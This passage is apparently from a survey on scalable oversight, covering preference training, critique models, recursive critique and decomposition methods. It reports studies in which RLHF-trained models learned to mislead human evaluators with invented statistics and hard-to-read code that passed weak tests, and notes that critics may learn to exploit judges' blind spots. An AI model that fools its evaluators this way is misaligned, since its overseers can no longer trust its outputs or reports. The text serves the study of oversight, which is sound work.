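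This could also explain the ROUGE-L result, because sensitivity to exact wording does no harm when the score depends on exact wording. It's less clear how it would explain the two-word result, since Razin and colleagues' theory predicts the same weakness even for answers of a single token (a word or word fragment). Both explanations may be partly right.

The two-stage method isn't always better, either. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares it with direct training, assuming unlimited data, when the policy or reward model may not be expressive enough. The two-stage method does at least as well if the policy can't represent the ideal behaviour but the reward model can represent the true reward. If only the reward model is limited, direct training does at least as well. The methods perform equally well when neither model is limited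 or when both have equivalent limitations.

Shi and colleagues also construct a case with limited data where the reward model has a clear advantage. Only *k* of the *d* features of the first token affect the reward. With *n* comparisons, the error from an ideal method of fitting the reward model shrinks in proportion to (*k* log *d*)/*n*, whereas direct training's error shrinks in proportion to *d*/*n*. If 10 features out of 1,000 matter, *k* log *d* is about 69, so the reward model would need roughly a fourteenth as many comparisons to reach the same error, ignoring constants. Direct training can't benefit in the same way because the probabilities the policy assigns to each token have to reflect how good all the possible continuations would be. Those probabilities therefore depend on what the starting model tends to write as well as on the simple reward.

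These experiments compare two ways of using preferences, so they don't measure how preferences compare with demonstrations. But imitation also trains a policy directly, and Swamy and colleagues expect similar arguments to apply to it.

### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

A model trained on many people's judgements can be more reliable than any of those people, provided their mistakes are independent. Suppose each person judges correctly 60% of the time. If 101 people judge the same question independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all make the same mistakes, the majority will be right only 60% of the time, however many people judge.

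Most real cases are probably somewhere in between. If each judge is right 70% of the time on 80% of questions, and the other 20% are so misleading that each judge is right only 20% of the time, a single label is still right 60% of the time overall.

| Labels per question | Independent mistakes | Identical mistakes | Some misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 60% | 74% |
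| 101 | 98% | 60% | 80% |

With 11 labels per question, a developer could hardly tell the first column from the last. With 101, the majority label is right on nearly all ordinary questions and wrong on nearly all misleading ones, and more labels won't change that.

Fitting a reward model works much like voting, because it finds the one set of scores that best fits many inconsistent choices. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so that occasional careless clicks wouldn't distort the scores. Neither technique helps when most judges make the same mistake.

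Stiennon and colleagues report that in an earlier project, the labellers liked summaries that copied text from the post, and the resulting model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Hiring more labellers with the same taste wouldn't have helped. In their own project, Stiennon and colleagues gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback, and the labellers ended up agreeing with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). This worked because the researchers could judge summaries well enough to correct the labellers, which they couldn't do on a task that nobody can judge well.

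A reward model can add biases of its own. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries. When an edit shortened the summary, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

Training also makes shared mistakes more harmful than the table suggests. The table keeps the proportion of misleading cases fixed at 20%, but a model rewarded for misleading answers will produce more of them.

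### When training makes wrong answers more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens when nobody intends it. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They tried two reward models for this task, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

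The second task was programming, and the researchers didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for it. In a pilot study, judges mostly checked programs by running two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available for each problem. This reward correlated with human judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges' verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63).

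Forty-five evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and were paid more for correct verdicts.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in outputs approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong verdicts | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
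| Wrong outputs approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models themselves barely became more accurate. The last row covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which problems it failed.

Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or gave irrelevant evidence when defending a wrong answer. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One evaluator approved a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programming model learned to write tangled code with fewer separate functions, so evaluators found the logic harder to follow and had to rely on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the original model's program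 failed the evaluator's first test but passed 58% of the full set.

Evaluators were just as careful with the trained model. They used the full three minutes on questions from both models, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether the output was correct, the models did become more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. The problem therefore seems to be basing rewards on human judgement, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

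With the task-specific reward on questions, training raised the share of wrong answers that each evaluator approved from below half to above half. If every wrong answer had the average chance of fooling each evaluator, and evaluators erred independently, a majority vote of 101 evaluators would have approved about 3% of wrong answers before training and about 99.9% afterwards. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so the actual change would be less extreme, but collecting more votes after training could make the verdicts worse.

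The study's models are small by current standards, and evaluators with more time or skill might have done better. The programming result comes from only ten students and is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The evidence on questions is stronger because it comes from 35 evaluators, and two reward models gave similar results.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the models' internal activity. A similar method had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but theirs did little better than guessing on the model trained in the ordinary way.

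### What happens as the judge's advantage disappears

When judging is much easier than doing and judges' mistakes are mostly random, preference training can produce better work than the judges could demonstrate. As this gap in difficulty narrows, the scheme should gradually weaken. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments without a gap, the second stage stopped helping but didn't make the summaries noticeably worse. A developer can detect this by comparing the two-stage model with a directly trained one, and can decide whether the labellers' time would be better spent writing demonstrations.

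Mistakes that judges share can make feedback fail even when judging is much easier than doing. Developers commonly use human approval both to train a model and to measure its progress, so a model that gets better at fooling people will appear to be improving. Wen and colleagues could distinguish this from real improvement only because they had answer keys and thorough program tests. Spot checks by developers may not reveal the problem, since the same arguments can fool them too. A stronger drift penalty limits how far a model can exploit the judges, but also how much it can improve. AI judges, or training labels from a weaker model, help only if their mistakes differ from the ones people make.

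## How much does a judge gain from AI-written critiques?

The evaluators who approved misleading programs in the 2024 experiment had run their own tests, but not the ones that would have failed. If someone had given them a failing input, they could have run it and seen the problem. A *critique* is a written comment that points out a specific flaw in an answer, so the judge can check one claim instead of searching the whole answer for mistakes.

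In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a 50-page proof. Confirming that the whole proof is valid may be infeasible, but a reader can often tell whether one step follows from the one before. A step that doesn't follow is an example of what they call a *witness*, evidence that proves an error and that a judge can verify by reading only a small part of the answer. Counterexamples and failing test cases are also witnesses.

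A critique can also help by making the judge check more carefully. In one transcript from Elasky and colleagues, a judge working alone approved an incorrect program after tracing the sample inputs and one trivial case. When a critic objected, the judge worked through an input that neither model had tried and rejected the program.

Critiques only help if the critic finds flaws that the judge would have missed and the judge can tell real flaws from invented ones. Suppose a judge alone catches 30% of flawed answers. A critic names the real flaw in 80% of flawed answers, but also invents a flaw in half of the good ones. If the judge believes 90% of the real flaws and 20% of the invented ones, and the judge and critic miss flaws independently, together they catch about 80% of flawed answers. The invented flaws lead the judge to reject 10% of the good answers. If the judge can't tell the difference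 and believes 60% of both kinds, they catch 64% of flawed answers and reject 30% of the good ones. If the critic only finds flaws that the judge would have found anyway, the catch rate stays at 30%, and the judge still rejects good answers whenever it believes an invented flaw.

### Help with judging summaries

Saunders and colleagues ran the first detailed test in 2022. They trained a model to imitate human-written critiques of summaries that each covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. They asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw eight critiques from the model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

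Labellers with critiques found about 50% more flaws than those without, and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were more serious. In summaries written by the model, labellers found a flaw 54% of the time without critiques and 78% of the time with them.

Some of those extra flaws could have been bad suggestions that the labellers accepted. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries containing a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time with critiques and 27% without. The people who planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted labellers' objections valid, compared with 73% for unassisted labellers. Because assisted labellers raised more objections, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, but invalid ones must also have risen, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

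The summaries weren't very hard to judge, since the task took people about ten minutes at most. The experiment therefore shows that critiques make people more thorough, but not that critiques help people judge work that would be too hard for them to judge alone.

### Flaws that models detect but don't state

If a model can tell that an answer is bad but can't say why, a judge has nothing to check. Saunders and colleagues measured this with the answer-picking method described earlier, choosing between two of a model's answers in two ways. In one, they took the answer the model scored as less likely to be flawed. In the other, the model criticised both answers, a person rated how serious each criticism was, and they took the answer with the less serious flaw.

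For summaries, selecting answers by the model's scores worked better than selecting them by its critiques, and the gap remained in larger models. Saunders and colleagues concluded that models have relevant knowledge that they don't put into critiques. But a score can also reflect clues that aren't flaws, such as a writing style typical of careless labellers. Scores also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on six-digit addition and reading comprehension.

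*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides data for testing this more directly. Its five datasets contain long solutions to problems in areas including medicine, mathematics, science and coding. Experts either confirmed that each solution was correct or identified what was wrong with it. Models had to say whether a solution was flawed and, if so, name the error. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at saying whether a solution was flawed, but worse at naming the error.

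The medical results suggest that AI critics can find flaws that human judges miss. The best model named the error in 80% of flawed solutions, while a single clinician named it in 34%. These figures depend on another AI model's judgement of whether each description of the error matched the experts' description.

The hardest material was a set of arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong in 40% of these arguments, and human experts did so in 26%. The experts often disagreed with each other, so some of the arguments may not have a single clear error.

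Training a critic only on its verdicts would reward arguments like these. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) noticed this problem when training a model to grade mathematical proofs. They rewarded the model for matching an expert's score, so it could earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it invented the flaw. They then trained a second model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and made the first model's reward depend on this check as well. The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96 out of 1, and the scores stayed as accurate as before. But the second model also measured this improvement, so some of the gain could come from the first model learning to satisfy it.

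### Critics for code

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. This required people to judge the critiques, which is difficult when a critique omits a bug that the judge hasn't noticed either. The researchers paid contractors to insert bugs into model-written code and describe them, so that the contractors had known bugs to look for when they ranked critiques. They also asked the contractors to make each bug subtle enough that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts.

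CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than human reviewers, although the reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The more claims a critic makes, the more real bugs it finds and the more nonexistent bugs it reports. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They generated 28 candidate critiques of each answer, added a bonus to each critique's reward-model score for every passage it commented on, and chose the critique with the highest total. A larger bonus led to more thorough critiques with more false or trivial complaints. They didn't know which balance would be best for training, because testing each setting would have required a new set of human feedback.

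Contractors who edited the model's critique caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones, though they still reported more invented bugs than people working without the model.

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which didn't involve code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, contractors who reviewed the answer agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the rating. When other contractors re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time. Because CriticGPT also selected which answers to flag, the difference between these rates doesn't cleanly measure how much critiques help a judge. Contractors would have found more problems in a well-selected sample even if the critiques had been useless.

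The experiment also didn't test whether models trained with critiques write better code. McAleese and colleagues warn that critics may remove some human biases but introduce new ones. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gives a possible example. Four people who rated a conference paper after reading the same AI critique gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique might have helped the four agree on the right rating, or it might have anchored them. Four ratings can't show which happened, but if the critique anchored them, their ratings contain less information than four independent reviews.

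### The cost of checking compared with writing

By late 2025, OpenAI was using an automated reviewer on every proposed change to its own code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that developers ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. They therefore accept missing some bugs, and want comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

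Suppose fixing a bug later takes an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment is then worth making only if it has more than a 37.5% chance of being right. False alarms don't waste developers' time during training, so OpenAI uses separate checkers there that try to catch as many errors as possible.

The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, while CriticGPT saw only a short piece of code. Giving a model these tools helped it catch more serious problems with fewer false alarms, so the trade-off between bugs found and bugs invented can change.

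Checking code can also take much less computation than writing it. Writing a correct change often means exploring many possibilities, but a few well-chosen tests may be enough to show that a change is wrong. Trębacz and colleagues gave the reviewer a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, and it still caught a large share of the serious problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. But as they reduced its computation, its catch rate fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. Their evaluation also couldn't include problems that nobody had found.

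In everyday use, the reviewer commented on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Those comments led to a code change 46% of the time, compared with 53% for comments on human-written changes. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. These rates are only a rough measure of effectiveness, since a developer may act on a bad comment or ignore a good one.

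### When finding the flaw is the hard part

Finding a flaw in a program can be harder than writing a correct one. Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, gave models 324 wrong programs from programming competitions and asked for an input that would make each one fail. OpenAI's o3-mini succeeded on fewer than 9% of them, although its competition rating suggested that it could solve about 48% of the problems from scratch. Showing it a correct solution barely helped.

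Sinha and colleagues chose programs with subtle errors that random testing couldn't find. The programs had passed a median of 17 tests before failing one. The models also date from early 2025, so current ones may do much better. Still, a model that can solve a problem evidently can't always find the flaw in someone else's solution.

Marro and colleagues found the opposite pattern when eight models wrote, answered and criticised mathematics questions. The share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99% across models, while 88–96% of critiques agreed with a stronger model's verdict. They conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them. But these percentages have different baselines, like the solve rates and judging scores discussed earlier, and the questions weren't selected for subtle errors.

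There is stronger evidence that weak judges can settle a dispute about a specific flaw. Even GPT-3.5, by far the weakest model at answering the questions, usually agreed with human adjudicators about whether a critique was right. Replacing the humans with a weak model barely changed the ranking of the eight models. These results might not hold if developers train critics to win, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests that exploiting a judge's blind spots is easier to learn than convincing the judge of the right solution.

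Human judges' own expectations can also affect their judgments. In experiments on confirmation bias, Recchia and colleagues found no overall benefit from simple protocols, but people who first read arguments for both possible answers were more accurate when the model was wrong. This may not have helped overall because arguments against a right answer also lower trust in it. In a second experiment, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Guidance from the model on how to do the research didn't prevent this.

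### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is still too hard to judge, another critic could criticise the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether each further level of critique makes judging easier. They recruited 32 graduates to work on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, a participant saw two people's solutions, criticised them and chose an answer. At the second, a participant saw two solutions and two critiques of them, then chose an answer.

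Each new level takes more work, so the researchers compared it with majority votes among solutions or critiques that took about the same total effort. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and the last column gives the score for the better of those votes.

| Task | One person's solution | Critique | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
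| English reading | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Chinese reading | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil-service exam | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Accuracy rises with each level of critique, but voting alone produces most of the improvement over a single solution. A critique of critiques beat the best vote by 4 percentage points in mathematics, which is fewer than three of the 64 questions, and by less than 2 points on the other tasks. A third level, tested on two of the tasks, beat voting by about 3 to 4 points.

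The rising scores also don't show that criticising a critique is easier in itself. Participants at higher levels saw all the earlier work, so they may have done better simply because they had more information.

Wen, Lou and colleagues then had people judge solutions and critiques by AI models on harder questions, where the models outperformed the participants. People who saw the models' solutions did much better than people working alone, and usually somewhat better than the models. But adding a third level lowered human accuracy in three of the four combinations of model and task. At that level, people scored between 0.8 points below and 3.9 points above the model's second-level answers, so they would have done nearly as well by accepting those answers. The experiment also left out questions the model always got wrong, where an overseer would be most useful.

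When models did all the judging, extra levels of critique mostly didn't help. Qwen2.5-14B chose correctly 52–56% of the time, depending on the level, when one input was right and the other wrong, and it found the right answer less than 2% of the time at every level when both were wrong. These models are small and old by current standards, but stacking critiques will have the same problem whenever the critics share a blind spot.

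### What an empty list of flaws means

As with security holes in code, critics can prove that an answer is bad but not that it is good. Marro and colleagues count an answer as correct if no critic can produce a flaw that the judge confirms, and they note that stronger critics might later overturn the result. They also let critics object that an answer is too obscure to check, so a model can't pass by leaving out the difficult steps.

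Some wrong answers did survive. In 4.2% of pairs of surviving answers to the same question, the two answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. For pairs from the strongest models, the figure was at most 0.4%. This could mean that critics miss fewer errors in strong models' work, or that strong models make the same errors as each other.

Running more checks helps if each one has a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. Shao and colleagues labelled a proof correct when repeated checks found no confirmed flaw, and in their most intensive search they continued until a proof passed 64 checks. If each check independently had a 5% chance of finding a particular flaw, all 64 would miss it about 4% of the time, and with a 1% chance, about 53% of the time. If the verifier can't recognise the flaw, more checks won't help. Shao and colleagues report that their automatic labels agreed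 well with experts' judgments, but experts can only confirm this for proofs they can judge.

When critics stop finding real flaws, a judge may think the answers have improved. Suppose 30% of answers are flawed, and review catches 80% of those with no false alarms. Then 76% of answers get a clean review, and about 8% of these are flawed. Now suppose 30% of answers are still flawed, but the flaws are subtler and review catches only 20% of them. Then 94% of answers get a clean review, and about 26% of these are flawed.

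A critic that always has to report something will instead raise more objections that don't hold up. That is easier to notice, but it would also happen if the generator were actually improving. If the judge reliably rejects the invented flaws, the scheme weakens gradually until the judge is effectively working alone. But if developers train the generator to get clean reviews, they reward it for flaws the critic can't find, and the scheme can fail outright.

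Trębacz and colleagues use the same underlying model to generate code and to review it, and they acknowledge that they have no clean, direct way to measure whether the reviewer is losing its advantage. They compare how often it finds useful problems in human-written and model-written code. They have also seen that fewer accepted changes need bug fixes later. This is better evidence because it doesn't depend on what the reviewer noticed, though it only covers bugs that eventually show up.

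Leike suggested testing judges with planted flaws. A falling catch rate would be a clear warning, but a steady one is less reassuring, because McAleese and colleagues found that planted bugs differed from natural ones. A critic could keep finding planted bugs while missing more and more of the natural ones.

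## Can a judgement too hard for one person be broken into easy ones?

An answer that survives criticism may still be wrong. *Decomposition* means splitting a question into sub-questions whose answers together settle it. If the sub-questions cover everything that matters and people can judge the answer to each, they have grounds to accept the whole answer as well as to reject it.

Few people could reliably say which of two designs for a city's transit system is better. But someone could ask which design costs less, which serves passengers better, and what might go wrong with each. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption to the city. An estimate of construction costs can start from what similar projects cost.

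### Iterated amplification

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, used the transit example to explain *iterated amplification*, a way of training a model on questions too hard for any person to answer or judge alone. The training repeats a cycle:

1. A person takes a question and asks a sub-question that would help to answer it.
2. A copy of the current model answers, and the person uses that answer to choose the next sub-question.
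3. After a fixed number of sub-questions, the person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. The model learns to give the combined answer directly, without the sub-questions. The improved model then answers the sub-questions in the next cycle.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can only answer questions they could have answered alone, and the model learns those. Once the model can handle easy questions, the person can answer slightly harder ones by splitting them, and the model learns those too. If this keeps working, the final model approximates the work of a very large team. With three sub-questions per question, ten levels of splitting would produce about 59,000 questions at the lowest level.

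Training needs far more examples than a person could produce, so a second model learns to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers. This second model then generates most of the training data.

AlphaZero learned chess and Go by a similar cycle, in which a search finds better moves than the program would have chosen alone and the program learns to imitate them. But the rules of these games determine who won, while iterated amplification has no outside measure of success. A good answer is defined only by how the person splits up questions and combines the answers.

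Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the model must predict where an item ends up after many moves. A question about 40 moves can be split by asking where the item is after 20 moves, then where an item starting from that position is after 20 more. The model learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the right answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of how to split a question, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

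In these tests, a program split the questions and always had a sensible way to do it. The results show that the cycle can be stable without an answer key, but not whether people can split real questions.

### Recursive reward modelling

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes *recursive reward modelling*, in which people split up the work of evaluating an output. Developers first train an assistant with ordinary human feedback on a task people can judge. The assistant then helps people judge a more capable system on a harder task, and that system can later help them judge the next one.

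Suppose the task is to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel to decide each reward would take far too long, so assistants summarise the plot, check the grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the prose. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, so they can judge whether the assistants do them well.

The list of jobs has to be complete. If no assistant checks whether the ending makes sense, training can push endings in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one system propose the list and another look for gaps in it.

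For both methods, a small advantage at every step is enough, so judging the task as a whole doesn't have to be much easier than doing it. In iterated amplification, a person working with several copies of the model has to do only slightly better than one copy. In recursive reward modelling, evaluating an output with an assistant's help has to be somewhat easier than producing it, and the assistant's job has to be simpler and narrower than the job it helps to evaluate.

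Both methods also work only if people can judge each part without understanding the whole, and if errors don't accumulate. Leike and colleagues compare the argument for trusting the last system to a proof by induction: if the first system is trustworthy, and each trustworthy system leads to another, then all of them are. They leave open whether one system's small mistakes would cause larger ones in the next.

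### How small errors add up

Suppose each question splits into three sub-questions, with four levels below the original question. The tree contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 questions. If each has an independent 99% chance of being answered correctly, and the final answer is right only if all 121 answers are, the final answer has a 0.99¹²¹, or about 30%, chance of being right.

One remedy is to answer every question several times and take the majority answer. With three independent answers, the majority is wrong on about 0.03% of questions, and the final answer is right 96% of the time. As with human judges, voting doesn't help if the copies all make the same mistakes. In the last column of the table, each question has a 0.1% chance of being one that every copy gets wrong, and the other errors are independent.

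| Answers per question | Independent errors | Shared errors | A tenth of errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 96% | 30% | 86% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 30% | 89% |

Adding more answers can never raise the figure in the last column above 89%. The remaining errors are also the hardest to notice, because all the copies agree.

Real trees may tolerate errors better than this. A wrong estimate of one maintenance cost might not change which transit design is better, and the person combining the answers might spot a figure that doesn't fit. But Christiano and colleagues saw errors build up slightly even on their simple tasks. Accuracy was a little lower at each level than at the level below, because every answer depended on several others.

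Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took voting much further. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose each move. For every move, the system kept collecting answers until one was *k* votes ahead of all the others. If a single answer is right with probability *p*, and every wrong answer is the same, the vote picks the right move with probability

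1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)*ᵏ*).

With *p* = 0.99 and a lead of three votes, each move has about a one in a million chance of being wrong, so the system would finish the puzzle without an error about 34% of the time. A lead of four raises that to 99%. The model's actual error rate was well below 1%, and the system made every move correctly with a lead of three.

Voting works here only if the right move is more common than any single wrong one. This was true for every move, but the errors weren't fully independent. If they had been, the first two answers would both have been wrong on no more than one or two of the million moves. The actual number of such moves was much higher until the researchers discarded answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, which tended to come from a model whose reasoning had gone wrong. One move still took 18 rounds of voting.

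Every call also received the strategy for solving the puzzle, so the model never had to work out how to split it. Meyerson and colleagues say they were testing whether models can carry out a plan, not whether they can come up with one.

Even with only three answers to each of 121 questions, someone must produce or check 363 answers. Debate is designed to avoid much of this work by letting an opponent choose which part the judge inspects.

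### Summarising whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021) tried decomposition on book summaries, which people are slow to judge. Labellers took over 12 hours on average to read a book, so the researchers used software to cut each book into about 200 passages. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one summary was left. A single step took a labeller less than a fiftieth of the time needed to read and summarise a book.

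For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale of 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and more than 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but on average the model's summaries were much worse and often read like lists of events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir left out the fact that he became president.

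Summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries at any individual step. In *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, and the rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance. The model had only a short passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". Labellers compared each later summary with the earlier summaries it was based on, without going back to the book, so a later summary that repeated the marriage proposal would look accurate to them. Wu and colleagues think letting labellers consult the original text might have helped.

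Training on the upper levels didn't help either. A model trained on only the first branch of the tree did about as well as one trained on all of it, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before. The researchers never found out why, but one possible reason is that labellers agreed with each other less when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, so the feedback was least reliable where errors from lower levels had accumulated.

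The results at the lower levels were clearer, and they also bear on whether feedback works better than demonstrations. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect as a demonstration. Unlike in the earlier experiment with Reddit posts, the same labellers wrote the demonstrations and compared the outputs.

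Current models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need it split into parts. A person judging the summary still has to either spend 12 hours reading the book or trust something the model produced.

### When each person sees only a fragment

*Factored cognition* is the hypothesis that people can solve complex problems by splitting them into small tasks, each of which makes sense on its own. Someone could then do one of the tasks without knowing what the problem was.

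The research organisation Ought (2020) tested this on film reviews. An expert read a whole review, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with sub-claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw a single step, such as one sub-claim with its quotations, and estimated how likely it was to be true. The claim passed only if every step passed.

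Judges who saw a claim with no evidence did no better than chance. With two levels of evidence, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, so it was right 69% of the time. Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time. But Ought chose the pass mark after seeing the results, and other reasonable pass marks gave between 55% and 67%. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step.

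The mistakes are more informative than the scores. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant that they were immature adults. The evidence for this was scattered across the review, and no short quotation contained it. With a more typical pass mark, nine false claims got through, and in eight of those cases the judges didn't notice that important evidence was missing. The second expert couldn't warn them, because a quotation can't show that evidence is missing. Some true claims failed for a similar reason, since a whole paragraph could make it obvious that the reviewer liked a film even when no single sentence did.

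Ought expected that larger trees would help, and so would letting the second expert explain an objection in words. That expert could then at least point out missing evidence.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes a different experiment, from 2018, in which people worked on programming problems in ten-minute shifts. Nobody had seen the earlier work before their shift. The groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took the whole shift to read, and making the most progress when someone had left a self-contained next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder to hand over, since it often required understanding both the problem and the code. The organiser thought the experiment settled little, because the poor results could have come from the choice of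 problems, the teams or the software.

AI agents now routinely split work into sub-tasks. According to *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), people can usually check an agent's final result, for example by running the code, but the sub-tasks an agent invents rarely have an answer key. In the method the paper tests, an agent writes down weighted criteria for a sub-task before handing it to a copy of itself, so that it can't adjust the criteria to fit the result. Rewarding agents by these criteria helped little when the sub-tasks were nearly independent, and more when they depended on each other. However, the same model splits the task, does the work and marks it, so the same blind spot could affect all three steps.

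### What is lost when nobody sees the whole

Scattered clues are a problem for decomposition in general. Wu and colleagues give the example of love or resentment that builds up through small details across a novel. Each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the final summary at the top of the tree. In a mystery, nobody may know that a detail matters until much later.

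Critics of factored cognition accept that some work divides well, as on production lines, but point out that a general method of oversight has to divide whatever problem comes up. They also worry that people in a large tree pass upward what they find convincing, so an argument that reaches the top has been selected many times for being persuasive, which may have little to do with being true. This could happen even if everyone were honest.

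Defenders reply that organisations regularly do things no individual could. Christiano and colleagues add that a team of model copies should be easier to coordinate than a human team, because the copies have no rival interests or office politics. Critics answer that small companies whose staff share the same goals still struggle to coordinate, because finding out what a colleague knows takes work.

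A stronger reply is that the split doesn't have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, the model still has something to learn from. The trained model also answers the original question directly, without having to follow the split, and Christiano and colleagues expect it may learn to treat the problem as a whole.

That answers the complaint that splitting is wasteful, but it's less convincing as an answer to the complaint that splitting loses insights. Training pushes the model towards the answer that the person put together from the parts. If that person never noticed two characters falling in love, training would push a model that did notice away from its correct answer.

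### Steps that nobody can judge

Some sub-questions may stay hard however finely people split the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AI safety research, which is judging how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different model is secretly pursuing its own goals. This is a *fuzzy task*, one without clear criteria for success, on which competent experts may disagree. The paper argues that decomposition is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but says it is an open question how far that holds for alignment research. Someone also has to combine the answers, which is difficult when they are uncertain and share assumptions.

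The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) similarly notes that supervising a model step by step has worked best in mathematics, where each step has an answer that someone can check, and that open-ended work often lacks such answers.

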